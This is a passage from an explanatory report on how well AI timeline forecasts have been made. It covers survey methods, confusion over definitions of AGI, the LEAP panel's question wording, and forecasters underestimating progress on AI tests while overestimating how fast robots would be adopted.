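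Answers also depend on whether researchers ask how likely a milestone is by a given year or in what year it will reach a given probability. Each person answers for only three years or three probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must then fit a full curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps involve judgment, so a single median year is less exact than it looks.

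Even a clear definition may not help if people ignore it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel in New York where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can. Seven of ten panellists expected it by 2030, but eight of ten expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked about this, some said AGI more or less existed already.

LEAP has had trouble with wording as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrected its description of one result because the question had asked members to predict the panel's later judgment rather than say what they thought would happen. LEAP's AGI question also depends on the panel's later judgment.

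### How well forecasters have done

Recent forecasts of AI performance on tests have mostly been too cautious. LEAP's spring 2026 survey asked for the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so AI had nearly reached the forecasts with more than seven months left in the year. *Futures of Intelligence* also cites an analysis of AI tests from 2022 to 2025, which found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress.

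Forecasters have changed their minds quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers moved their date for machines that can do every task 13 years earlier. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that progress will be a good deal faster in 2026 than in 2025, though its author had previously expected it to be a bit slower. Such large revisions suggest that the earlier forecasts were not very reliable, and the new ones may not be either.

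The record for robots is less clear. State of AI wrongly predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off, as its *Why we were wrong about humanoids* acknowledges. Investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. But the prediction rested on doubts about whether the robots would be useful, and those doubts may still prove right. Well-known forecasts about self-driving cars and Lee's own forecast about delivery robots were too optimistic.

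Forecasters have often underestimated how soon AI would pass tests and overestimated how soon robots would spread. The evidence for the robot pattern is a few famous cases, including some predictions by people who were selling the product. But if both patterns continue, AI will master robotics design on a computer earlier than survey respondents expect, and the wait for useful robots will be longer than Cotra expects.
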